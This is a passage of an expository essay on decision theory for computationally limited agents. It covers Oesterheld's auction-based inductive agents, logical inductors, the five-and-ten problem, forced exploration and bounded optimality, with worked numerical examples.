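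An agent doesn't need to test every truthful hypothesis. Suppose it can choose between a guaranteed reward of 1/3 and a guaranteed reward of 2/3, and a hypothesis recommends the smaller reward and predicts 1/3. An agent that estimates 2/3 and takes the larger reward can ignore this hypothesis, because it never predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate.

The two requirements affect the agent's choices only in combination. Coverage forces the agent to raise its estimates at least to the level of every reliable promise. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn rewards that match those estimates, which it can do only by choosing well. Neither requirement involves probabilities or beliefs, so an agent can satisfy both without knowing the logical consequences of anything.

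### An auction among hypotheses

A criterion improves on perfect rationality only if some machine can meet it, so Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that an agent can meet theirs by running an auction. The idea draws partly on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting simple programs trade with one another.

Every hypothesis has some wealth in a virtual currency. In each round, the auction goes through these steps:

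1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent obtained.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

The winner's new wealth is its old wealth minus its bid, plus the reward and the allowance. The other hypotheses gain only the allowance.

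Each hypothesis must receive an infinite allowance over all rounds, but the total that the agent hands out per round must shrink towards zero on average. One allowance that meets both conditions gives 1/(n·i^2) to hypothesis i in round n. Hypothesis 1 receives 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. In round 1,000, all of the infinitely many hypotheses together receive less than 0.002.

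As an example of the auction, suppose that every round offers a choice between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi. There are two hypotheses, each with a starting wealth of 1. Hypothesis S recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6, while hypothesis P recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Each receives an allowance of 0.1/n in round n, and the first two digits are 1 and 0.

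| Round | Bid of S | Bid of P | Winner | Reward | Wealth of S afterwards | Wealth of P afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | P | 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | P | 0 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | S | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.38 | S | 0.6 | 1.21 | 0.41 |

P wins the first round, where it pays 0.9 and receives 1. In the second round it pays 0.9 and receives nothing. It still promises 0.9 in round 3, but it has only 0.35 left to bid, so S wins with 0.6. S then pays 0.6 and receives 0.6 in every round it wins, so its wealth grows only through the allowance.

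P's allowance raises its wealth just above 0.6 by round 32, so P wins the auction again and the agent bets on pi. If the digit is 0, P loses almost all its wealth and cannot win again until about round 12,700. If the digit is 1, P can afford its full bid of 0.9 in the next round. It then keeps winning the auction until its losses bring its wealth back down, which happens soon because it loses 0.4 per full bid on average.

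Oesterheld explained to Filan that the agent needs the free money, even though it pays for tests of hypotheses that have already done badly, because a good hypothesis can have bad luck. A hypothesis might be crucial to every future decision and still fail its first hundred tests. Without an allowance, it would then go broke, and the agent would never follow it again.

Testing a hypothesis is riskier than checking a prediction because the agent has to follow the hypothesis's recommendations, even if they turn out to be disastrous. Someone can ignore a forecast and still see whether it comes true, but a person who ignores advice to exercise more will never find out whether it was good. In the theory, the agent can lose at most 1 in any disaster, because all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and effects on later rounds do not count. A robot that wrecks itself during a test loses far more than that,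 and the criterion does not account for the additional loss.

### Why the auction meets both requirements

The proof that the agent does not overestimate tracks the total wealth of the hypotheses. The agent's estimate is always the winning bid, so whenever it overestimates, the winner pays more than it receives and total wealth falls by the difference. No hypothesis can go into debt, because none can bid more than it has and no reward is negative. The hypotheses' combined losses, and therefore the agent's total overestimation, cannot exceed their starting wealth plus all the allowances.

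In the example with S and P, this limit is about 3.5 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.0035 per round. Infinitely many hypotheses that share the allowance of 1/(n·i^2) together receive less than 24 in the first million rounds. If they all start with nothing, the agent cannot have overestimated by more than 0.000024 per round on average. If each started with the same positive amount, their total wealth would be infinite and would no longer limit overestimation. Oesterheld told Filan that the auction would then be chaos.

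The proof of coverage looks at a hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often. At each rejection, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid. It could not afford that promise, because otherwise it would have bid the full amount and the winning bid would have been at least as high. (It may still have won with a smaller bid, as P does in round 32.) Since no promise exceeds 1, its wealth at that moment was less than 1. Yet the allowance it has received grows without limit. It can only have lost this money in rounds that it won, which are its tests. In symbols,

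record ≤ present wealth − starting wealth − total allowance received.

At the start of every round in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis's wealth is below 1, while its total allowance goes to infinity. The record therefore goes to minus infinity, since the round itself can raise it by at most 1. Oesterheld and colleagues write this relation as an equation, which holds only if the winner always pays its full promise. The proof is still sound, because the record is even lower when lack of wealth reduces a bid. In the example, if the digit was 0, P's record after round 32 is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.7.

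A computer cannot run infinitely many hypotheses in one round, so each hypothesis starts with nothing and receives its first allowance only after a certain round. Until then it cannot bid, and the agent does not need to run it. The number of active hypotheses can grow as slowly as one likes, so the agent needs only slightly more computing power than the hypotheses do.

In the interview, Oesterheld also explained why the winning bids tend to approach the true rewards. Suppose options pay fixed amounts that some hypotheses can calculate. A hypothesis that recommends an option worth 0.6 and promises 0.55 would profit by 0.05 per round, but another that promises 0.6 outbids it. Competition removes the profit, and hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 run out of money.

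The auction is only one way to satisfy the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues chose a first-price auction because it is simple, and they note that the winner could just as well pay the second-highest bid.

### Payoffs the agent can count on

Three theorems describe what any agent that meets the criterion for all efficient hypotheses will earn, whether or not it uses an auction.

Theorem 3 deals with guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that in every round t there is an option a_t that pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it. Suppose also that an efficient calculation can pick out a_t and work out L_t. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the L_t:

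(r_1 + … + r_T)/T ≥ (L_1 + … + L_T)/T.

The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends a_t and promises a reward of L_t. When the agent tests this hypothesis, the reward is never less than promised, so the hypothesis's record cannot drop below 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least L_t. Since the agent does not overestimate on average, its rewards must also be at least that high on average.

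For example, suppose one option pays a sure 0.5 and another pays 0.7 if a stated multiplication is correct and nothing if it is wrong. A hypothesis can check the multiplication efficiently, recommend the better option and promise exactly what it pays. The agent will learn to earn as much as someone who checks every multiplication. Suppose instead that the second option's payoff depends on the last digit of a long number's smallest prime factor. Nobody knows an efficient way to find that factor, and without one the theorem guarantees only the 0.5. A reasonable reward therefore depends on how much the hypotheses can compute, as it should in a theory of limited agents.

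The guarantee has to be true and the relevant hypothesis has to be in the set, but nobody has to prove to the agent that the option is worth L_t.

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this result as protection against schemes that extract money from an agent. The classic case is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. If declining such bets would leave the agent with L_t, it will average at least L_t in the long run. The theorem also applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program declines it.

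Theorem 8 covers options with random payoffs, such as lottery tickets. If the payoffs of a_t are independent draws with means μ_t that can be computed efficiently, then with probability 1 the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of the μ_t. Consider a choice between a sure 0.3 and a ticket that pays 1 if a fair die shows 5 or 6. The ticket's mean payoff is 1/3, so the agent learns to earn at least 1/3 on average, which requires taking the ticket in nearly every round.

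The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the mean, μ_t − ε for some small ε. If it promised exactly μ_t, its record would rise and fall by chance. With the lower promise, its record rises by about ε per test in the long run. The agent cannot reject such a hypothesis forever, and since this is true for every ε, its estimates must approach the mean.

When all the options are lotteries whose means are easy to calculate, the agent thus learns to take the one with the highest expected utility. Expected utility theory starts by assuming this behaviour, whereas here it follows from two requirements about keeping promises, and only where the agent can do the calculation.

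Theorem 4 uses the earlier definition of pseudorandomness to extend the result to payoffs that are fixed in advance but that the agent cannot predict. (The paper's formula omits the division that turns a sum into an average, but the text and proof make the meaning clear.) If the payoffs the agent receives from a_t are pseudorandom in this sense, with efficiently computable means μ_t, then the agent's average reward in the limit is again at least the average of the μ_t.

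The payoffs must be unpredictable to the agent itself, which has more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise the agent could test a hypothesis unfairly. For example, if it could foresee which digits of pi were 0, it could use only those digits to test the hypothesis that recommends the bet, and even a promise of a modest payoff would appear false every time. If the agent cannot foresee the digits, it cannot bias its schedule of tests in this way.

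For the same reason, the agent has to decide whether a round is a test before it sees the reward. If it could decide afterwards, it could count as tests only the bets it had lost. The definition of a test does not by itself rule this out. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the list of tests as something the agent computes as it goes, and their auction determines the winner of each round before the reward arrives.

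Specialists consider this notion of randomness quite weak, which makes the theorem stronger because the theorem assumes less about the payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for binary payoffs under another definition of randomness, which requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains on the sequence.

### Betting on pi round after round

All this applies to the bet that Savage worried about. Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a sure payment x_t, which varies, and a payment equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2^t. The positions grow so quickly that computing the digits soon becomes hopeless. At one step per digit, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about a second in round 60 and some 40,000 years in round 100.

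One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x_t. Its advice isn't especially good, but its promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is never below x_t. An agent could still satisfy this condition by taking the sure payment every time, even when it is only 0.01.

Other hypotheses always recommend the bet and promise 1/2 − ε. If the agent cannot predict the digits, these hypotheses earn an average of 1/2 on any infinite series of tests, which is more than they promise, so the agent's estimate must rise to 1/2 as well. Together, the hypotheses raise its estimate to x_t or 1/2, whichever is larger, and its average reward must match.

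Suppose the sure payment x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. Betting on pi in every round earns 0.5 on average, and always taking the sure payment earns 0.55. To reach the required average of (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, the agent has to bet when the payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.8. It may depart from this rule infinitely often, for instance to test other hypotheses, as long as the share of rounds in which it does so goes to zero.

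Good's calculation of whether to compute a digit needed a probability of 1/2, which a logically omniscient agent could not assign. The BRIA has no such probability written into it and instead learns the threshold of 1/2 from its hypotheses' records. Different hypotheses promise 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and every other simple value for the bet, and those that promise more than 1/2 lose money.

However, the theory does not assign a value to any single bet. It does not determine how much a bet on the 10^100-th digit of pi is worth to an agent that will never see another such bet, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that it does not tell anyone at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The result for pi also assumes that an agent of this kind cannot predict pi's remote digits, which nobody has proved.

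### Why hypotheses must make promises

Psychologists have long known a simpler principle of learning, the law of effect, under which an animal repeats actions that have brought it satisfaction. Many learning algorithms use some version of it. An agent that applied it to rules of choice would follow whichever rule had earned the most when tried, so a hypothesis would only need to recommend a choice, without promising how much that choice will earn.

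Oesterheld and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Suppose each option is a number between 0 and 1 and pays that amount. A rule called Max always picks the largest number. Another rule, Timid, picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. Max never earns less than Timid, so any sensible agent should come to prefer it.

Suppose odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent tests Max only in odd rounds and Timid only in even rounds, Max earns 0.4 per test and Timid earns 0.6, so the agent concludes that Timid is better. But Max would average 0.65 if the agent followed it in every round, and Timid would average only 0.5.

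The schedule of tests is at fault, because it gave Max worse options to work with. The agent can't simply test both rules under the same conditions, because it does not know which conditions matter. Alternating the rules between odd and even rounds would work in some environments but is misleading in this one. Oesterheld and colleagues claim that every deterministic schedule is biased on some sequence of decisions.

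Because hypotheses make promises, the agent does not need comparable tests. A hypothesis that follows Max can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and it will keep every promise no matter when the agent tests it. Tests in odd rounds do not lower its record, because it promised only 0.4 there. If the agent still estimated 0.6 in even rounds, the hypothesis would outpromise it in all of them while keeping every promise, which coverage forbids. The agent therefore compares what the hypotheses promise in the same round and uses the tests only to find out which hypotheses' promises to trust.

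Random testing is the more familiar remedy. A doctor who assigns treatments at random can expect the two groups of patients to be alike even in ways nobody has measured, and an agent could likewise choose at random which rule to test. This works only if the agent's random choices are independent of the environment. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always arrange this in practice, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on it. This objection may matter less to an engineer with a good random number generator.

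Promises also allow hypotheses to specialise. A hypothesis can promise 0 in most rounds and bid seriously only once in 10,000 rounds, when a kind of problem comes up that it handles well. Its record cannot suffer from rounds when it promises 0, because no reward is below 0. The agent can therefore follow one hypothesis on chess problems and another on investments. Oesterheld told Filan that methods for minimising regret generally learn only which single expert is best overall.

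But requiring promises also limits what the agent must learn. A rule may pick excellent options even when no efficient calculation can predict their payoffs, and Theorems 3, 4 and 8 all assume that such a calculation supplies the guaranteed payoff or the mean. The agent only has to do as well as its hypotheses can reliably promise, which may be less than it would have got by following the best of their recommendations.

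### Plans that take more than one decision

So far the agent has looked only at the current round. Some longer tasks also fit this setting. If a game lasts ten moves and then restarts, the agent can treat a complete strategy for the game as one option and the final score as its reward. However, most tasks do not come in separate episodes, and choosing a strategy for the agent's whole life from a list is impractical.

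In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could instead promise a discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward of 1 counts as 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. The winner of an auction would receive its payment gradually as the rewards came in. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. The main complication is that a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 rounds may not win every auction the plan requires. A bad hypothesis may outbid it halfway through and ruin the plan, so the good hypothesis has to promise less from the start.

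*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a reply to the theory, takes this difficulty further. It credits Oesterheld with solving the problem that an agent cannot observe the results of actions it did not take, then asks how an auction could support long plans. One answer is to let a hypothesis buy a whole series of actions, together with the reward they lead to, for a single sum. The designer must then decide whether a later bidder can force that hypothesis to sell.

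If owners can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy up the distant future cheaply and live on the income, which shuts out better hypotheses. If owners must sell to anyone who offers more than the original price, the auction can select a worse action. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on the second day and a reward on the third, 15 for heads and 5 for tails (a larger scale than the 0 to 1 used so far). The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis would pay up to 10 for it. But a "hyena" can wait for the toss and offer slightly more than 10 if the coin lands heads. The first owner then collects about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of 7.5, and can no longer afford to bid 10. If another action is worth a sure 8, the auction will now select it, although the first action is better.

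One proposal in the reply is to let bidders make their offers conditional on the toss. This would keep the hyena out, but a hypothesis would then have to specify a price for every event that might affect its plan, even though it should need only the expected value. Another proposal is to run a separate prediction market that supplies accurate beliefs about such events. This is difficult because the market must be accurate about the events that matter for the agent's actions without being tied so closely to the auction that the agent stops exploring.

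Oesterheld and colleagues mention in a footnote that auctions in which hypotheses bid on combinations could coordinate several decisions, but they do not develop the idea. The four more recent conference papers on Oesterheld's ML Anthology page, from 2024 and 2025, instead study games between programs that can simulate each other, symmetries in games, players with imperfect memory, and AI assistants that interfere with what people observe.

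## Learning probabilities first and then maximising expected utility

A BRIA estimates its own rewards and has no beliefs about the digits of pi. Another way to deal with limited computation is to keep the rule of maximising expected utility and improve the agent's beliefs. A probability of 1/2 would be enough for the bet on a remote digit of pi, but to choose well in general, the agent needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute.

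*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for learning probabilities. A process that assigns probabilities is a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount at limited risk by betting against those probabilities.

### Prices for mathematical statements

The agent can be thought of as trading shares in mathematical statements, where a share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a statement on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell shares in it that day. A theorem prover slowly extends a list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent should have sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

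The agent's opponents are traders, programs that decide each day how many shares of which statements to buy or sell. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that it computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Many of the statements have not yet been proved or disproved, so a trader's shares have no definite value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every valuation that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

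Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit grows by 50 cents every day. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. If arithmetic proves that at least one of two statements is true but cannot prove either, a trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

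This standard is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker in the traditional argument needs to know only one logical fact that the agent does not, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Limiting the bookmaker's computing power makes this weaker standard achievable.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining all the efficient traders into one "trading firm" and finding prices at which the firm cannot gain much.

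A computer can list the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping the program when its time runs out. Trader k joins the firm on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, the firm includes a copy of the trader that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than b dollars. The copy's trades have a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the firm. The most that the firm can lose is therefore

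sum over all k and b of b·2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

If some trader could exploit the market, a copy of that trader with a large enough budget could too. The firm makes a fixed fraction of that copy's trades, and its other trades together can lose at most $2, so the firm would also make unlimited gains.

The algorithm reads the firm's strategy before it sets the day's prices. It could adjust any set of prices by raising the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, keeping each price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a statement, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain is then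 at most $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between. When the agent faces a new statement of this kind every day, its prices for them converge to 50 cents.

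### What the prices learn

If an efficient program can detect a pattern in mathematics, a trader can use that program to profit from prices that don't reflect the pattern. A logical inductor therefore has to learn every such pattern eventually.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits soon become hopeless to compute. Let statement n be that the n-th of these decimal digits is a 7. If no efficient method can predict the digits, even with access to the market's prices, the price of statement n on day n converges to 10 cents. If it repeatedly fell to 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares worth 10 cents on average. Once the theorem prover has worked out a digit, the price of that statement goes to 0 or $1. For binary digits, the price on day n converges to 50 cents, which gives the probability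 of 1/2 that Good's calculation needed.

A logical inductor can also learn regularities that it cannot prove in general. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but this can't be proved for all inputs. For large enough n, the logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is one of these three numbers, even if running the program would take far longer. Its probabilities for the three outputs also add up to nearly 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproven formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

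Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and the other ten follow. But they acknowledge that their algorithm does not make decisions, and that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", meaning what would be the case if something logically impossible were true. This matters for decisions because the choice a program makes is a mathematical fact, and to compare its options the program has to consider what would happen if it made a choice that it does not in fact make.

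### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty using an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. The usual formula for the expected utility of taking the $5 divides by the probability that the agent takes the $5. That probability is 0, so the calculation gives 0/0.

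An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though it gets whichever bill it takes.

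Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own axioms are strong enough to prove this.
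5. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove "if P is provable, then P is true" also prove P itself.

So P is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The second half of P is true only because the agent never takes the 10. More time to think would not help, because the agent has made no logical error.

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by having their agent take the 10 by default and require a proof to take the 5. An agent that searched for proofs of what each option pays, shortest first, and acted on the first one it found would take the 10. But replacing the simple payoff rule with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse may make the shortest proof a misleading one, like the proof of P.

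Giving the agent some uncertainty about its own choice avoids dividing by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did so. If it always goes left for this reason, it never learns anything about the right path.

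### Bets on actions the agent never takes

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows that a logical inductor may not discover the value of the $10 bill, even though it learns from experience. His agent faces the same choice in every round. It takes the $5 if the market's expected payoff conditional on taking the $5 is higher than that conditional on taking the $10.

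Garrabrant describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader uses it to keep the expected payoff at $5 for taking the 5 and about $0 for taking the 10, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the 5, because they are accurate. Its bets about the 10 apply only if the agent takes the 10, so they are cancelled and the trader gets its stake back. It can repeat this in every round. The other traders have too little money to move the price, and they cannot earn more by betting correctly on the 10, because those bets are cancelled too.

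Learning about pi is easier in this respect. The theorem prover eventually works out each digit regardless of the agent's bets, but the agent can settle bets about taking the $10 bill only by taking it.

The result shows only that some logical inductors fail. One reply to the post observes that a logical inductor would solve this example if it always respected the rules of propositional logic and gave probability 1 to whatever was already proven. But the example represents harder choices, in which the agent cannot prove what its options would lead to and has to generalise from experience. Oesterheld and colleagues' proposed criterion excludes the failure, because a hypothesis that recommended the larger bill and predicted its exact value would force the agent to raise its estimate.

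### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every option occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an option whenever the market's probability that it will do so falls below a small number ε. Because the agent does the opposite of what the market confidently predicts, the market cannot learn to predict when it will explore. Bets about the $10 bill now sometimes take effect, and the rich trader loses money on them. The agent learns to take the $10 bill in all but a fraction ε of rounds. If ε is 0.01, it earns an average of $9.95 a round.

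Exploration has to be unpredictable for this to work. If an agent could predict when it would explore, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

The obvious objection is that some actions are too dangerous to try. An agent that takes a fatal option with probability 0.001 in each decision has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions.

Even harmless exploration can mislead the agent, because an action taken unexpectedly may have different results from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who will not steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's program. A theft caused by random exploration may be impossible to predict, and the interviewer may see no point in punishing it. The applicant could therefore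 learn that stealing is worthwhile, although an applicant who regularly stole would not get the job.

In Garrabrant's numerical version, the agent gets the bill it takes in each round, plus $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the 5. An agent that takes the 10 except in 1% of rounds earns about $11 a round, and one that takes the 5 except in 1% of rounds earns about $104. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus in any given round is the same whichever bill the agent takes. By exploring, the agent therefore learns, correctly, that taking the 10 earns $5 more in that round, and it settles on the 10.

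This is close to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that someone has already predicted, and philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do there. Someone who thinks the agent should take the 10 will not see its choice as a failure. But the objection to exploration as a source of evidence still applies, because a few unpredictable choices cannot show the agent what a predictable habit would earn.

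### Knowing too much

The other obstacle in Garrabrant's post is that learning a fact can leave the agent worse off. In each round, the agent sees a random bit before choosing between the two bills. A powerful predictor does not see the bit but can work out what the agent would do in either case. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0.

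The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. This earns $5 half the time and $110 the other half, an average of $57.50. But an agent that has seen a 0 can no longer win the bonus, so it prefers the 10. If it has seen a 1, it cannot control what it would have done after a 0, so it again prefers the 10. It therefore almost always takes the 10 and averages about $10.

Before seeing the bit, the agent would have chosen to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant considers this a serious defect, because such an agent would want to replace its own decision theory. Similar situations arise in everyday life. Someone who refuses to answer questions only when she has a secret reveals that she has one, so she may need to refuse at other times too, even if that hurts her socially.

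Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, recommends following whatever policy seemed best before the agent learned anything. A Bayesian agent can do this because it can go back to its original probabilities to compare policies. Garrabrant argues that a logical inductor's beliefs do not work this way, and he knew of no way to combine them with updateless choice. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an updateless agent's earlier self must foresee every situation the agent might face, whereas a realistic agent will think of new possibilities later.

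### The best estimator for a given distribution

A designer can also apply the standard of bounded optimality to beliefs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel do something like this in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They begin with a probability distribution over questions, much as Russell and Subramanian begin with one over environments. Let f(x) be the true numerical answer to question x, and let P(x) be the estimate that a polynomial-time program P gives. The program is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

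average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + a negligible amount.

The averages are over the given distribution, and the negligible amount shrinks towards zero as the questions get larger.

For example, suppose every question asks whether some binary digit of pi is 1. A tenth of the questions are about digits that are easy to compute, and the rest are about remote digits that no efficient program can predict. The best efficient program computes the easy digits and answers 1/2 to everything else, so its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. A program that always answered 1/2 would have an error of 0.25. Under this definition, 1/2 is the right estimate for a remote digit because no efficient program does better over the whole distribution.

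Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, the quality of a belief depends on the distribution of questions that the designer expects, just as the best mail-sorting program depended on how often letters arrived. A logical inductor needs no such distribution, since it learns from whatever the theorem prover proves.

Better estimates do not by themselves solve the five-and-ten problem. The definition assumes that every question has a true answer f(x), so someone must first specify what an agent whose program always takes the $5 would have received for taking the $10. A designer can easily do this by imagining a different program installed in the agent, but the agent has only its own program to reason about.

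## What each approach costs in knowledge and computation

A boundedly optimal program is by definition the best that its machine can run, but finding it takes knowledge of the tasks the agent will face and possibly far more computation than the agent will ever do. The builder of a BRIA can know much less in advance, but the finished agent needs more computing power than the rules it learns from.

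### Finding the best program

A designer could follow the proof that a best program exists and find that program by scoring every program and keeping the winner, but this works only for tiny memories. At a billion programs a second, scoring every 40-bit program would take about 18 minutes, and scoring every 64-bit program would take about 585 years. The 8-megabyte computer in Russell and Subramanian's chess example has a million times as much memory as a 64-bit program needs.

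If the designer could add memory without limit, there might be no best program. According to Blum's speed-up theorem, cited in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever longer and faster ones. A fixed memory limits program length, so each machine has a best program, but a machine with more memory may have a better one.

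For programs that run a fixed list of rules, dynamic programming avoids most of this search. But it takes on the order of n²L steps for n rules, where L is their total running time in the designer's chosen unit. Switching from seconds to milliseconds raises the number of comparisons for 40 rules from 1.3 million to 1.3 billion, although each running time has only three more digits. If the running times of the 40 rules were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, L would exceed a trillion, and the method would take longer than trying all 2^40 sequences.

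According to Russell and Subramanian, standard techniques that round the running times get as close to the optimum as the designer likes in polynomial time. They have no proof that finding the exact optimum is hard, but they report a result by John Binder about a designer who has no formula for the deadlines and can only ask an oracle how likely the deadline is to have arrived by a given time. In the worst case, any method that finds the best sequence has to consult the oracle exponentially many times. For example, if there are 40 rules and each takes twice as long to run as the one before, each of the 2^40 selections of rules finishes at a different time, so about a trillion of the oracle's answers could matter.

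A designer who knows the shape of the distribution can avoid this difficulty. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in an interval, she needs on the order of n² steps when the interval is longer than L and n³ when it is shorter.

All these shortcuts work because only a rule's quality and running time matter. The designer can therefore discard whole groups of sequences without examining them, such as all those that run a worse rule after a better one. Arbitrary programs have no such structure. Changing one instruction can make a good chess program crash, and often the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it.

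### Das's objections

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, supports bounded optimality as the goal of agent design but sees two difficulties. The definition assumes a set of problems that the agent can expect to face, and it is not obvious how to choose that set. Even given that set, finding a program and proving it optimal will usually be intractable. In his words, the theory has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer". He still considers it more sensible for the designer to optimise once than for the agent to optimise for every decision.

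Das illustrates both difficulties with an agent called Mary, who makes 100 predictions. Each time, she sees some data, guesses 0 or 1, learns the right answer, and earns 1 if she was correct. A perfect Bayesian would start with a probability for every possible relation between the data and the answers and update them all after each round, which takes far too much computation. Mary could instead store the examples and fit a new classifier every round, combine many decision trees, or adjust a simple formula after each answer. None of these methods is clearly best in every domain, so her designer must decide which domains Mary will face before choosing one, and even then may be unable to prove the choice optimal.

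Sometimes an optimal method exists. In one version of the multi-armed bandit problem, each slot machine's payoffs follow a fixed distribution and the gambler discounts later rewards at a constant rate. The best strategy is to calculate a number, the Gittins index, from each machine's own record and play the machine with the highest index. Das says that people hailed this discovery as almost miraculous. If the payoffs change over time or an adversary picks them, it is hard even to say what the best strategy would be.

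If one program has to book flights, order meals and hold conversations, these tasks must share its time and memory, so the best program overall may be mediocre at each of them. This makes the choice of problems even more important, because a designer who leaves out a task will give its share of the time and memory to the others.

Das recommends that we stop insisting on proof, test programs on problems that are as realistic as possible, and use the best one anybody knows. For an agent that looks after someone's finances, this would be the program we would trust with our own money. This is sound engineering, but it gives up much of what the definition offered. The best known program may be far from the best possible one, and a realistic test still reflects someone's view of which problems the agent will meet.

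### When the designer expects the wrong problems

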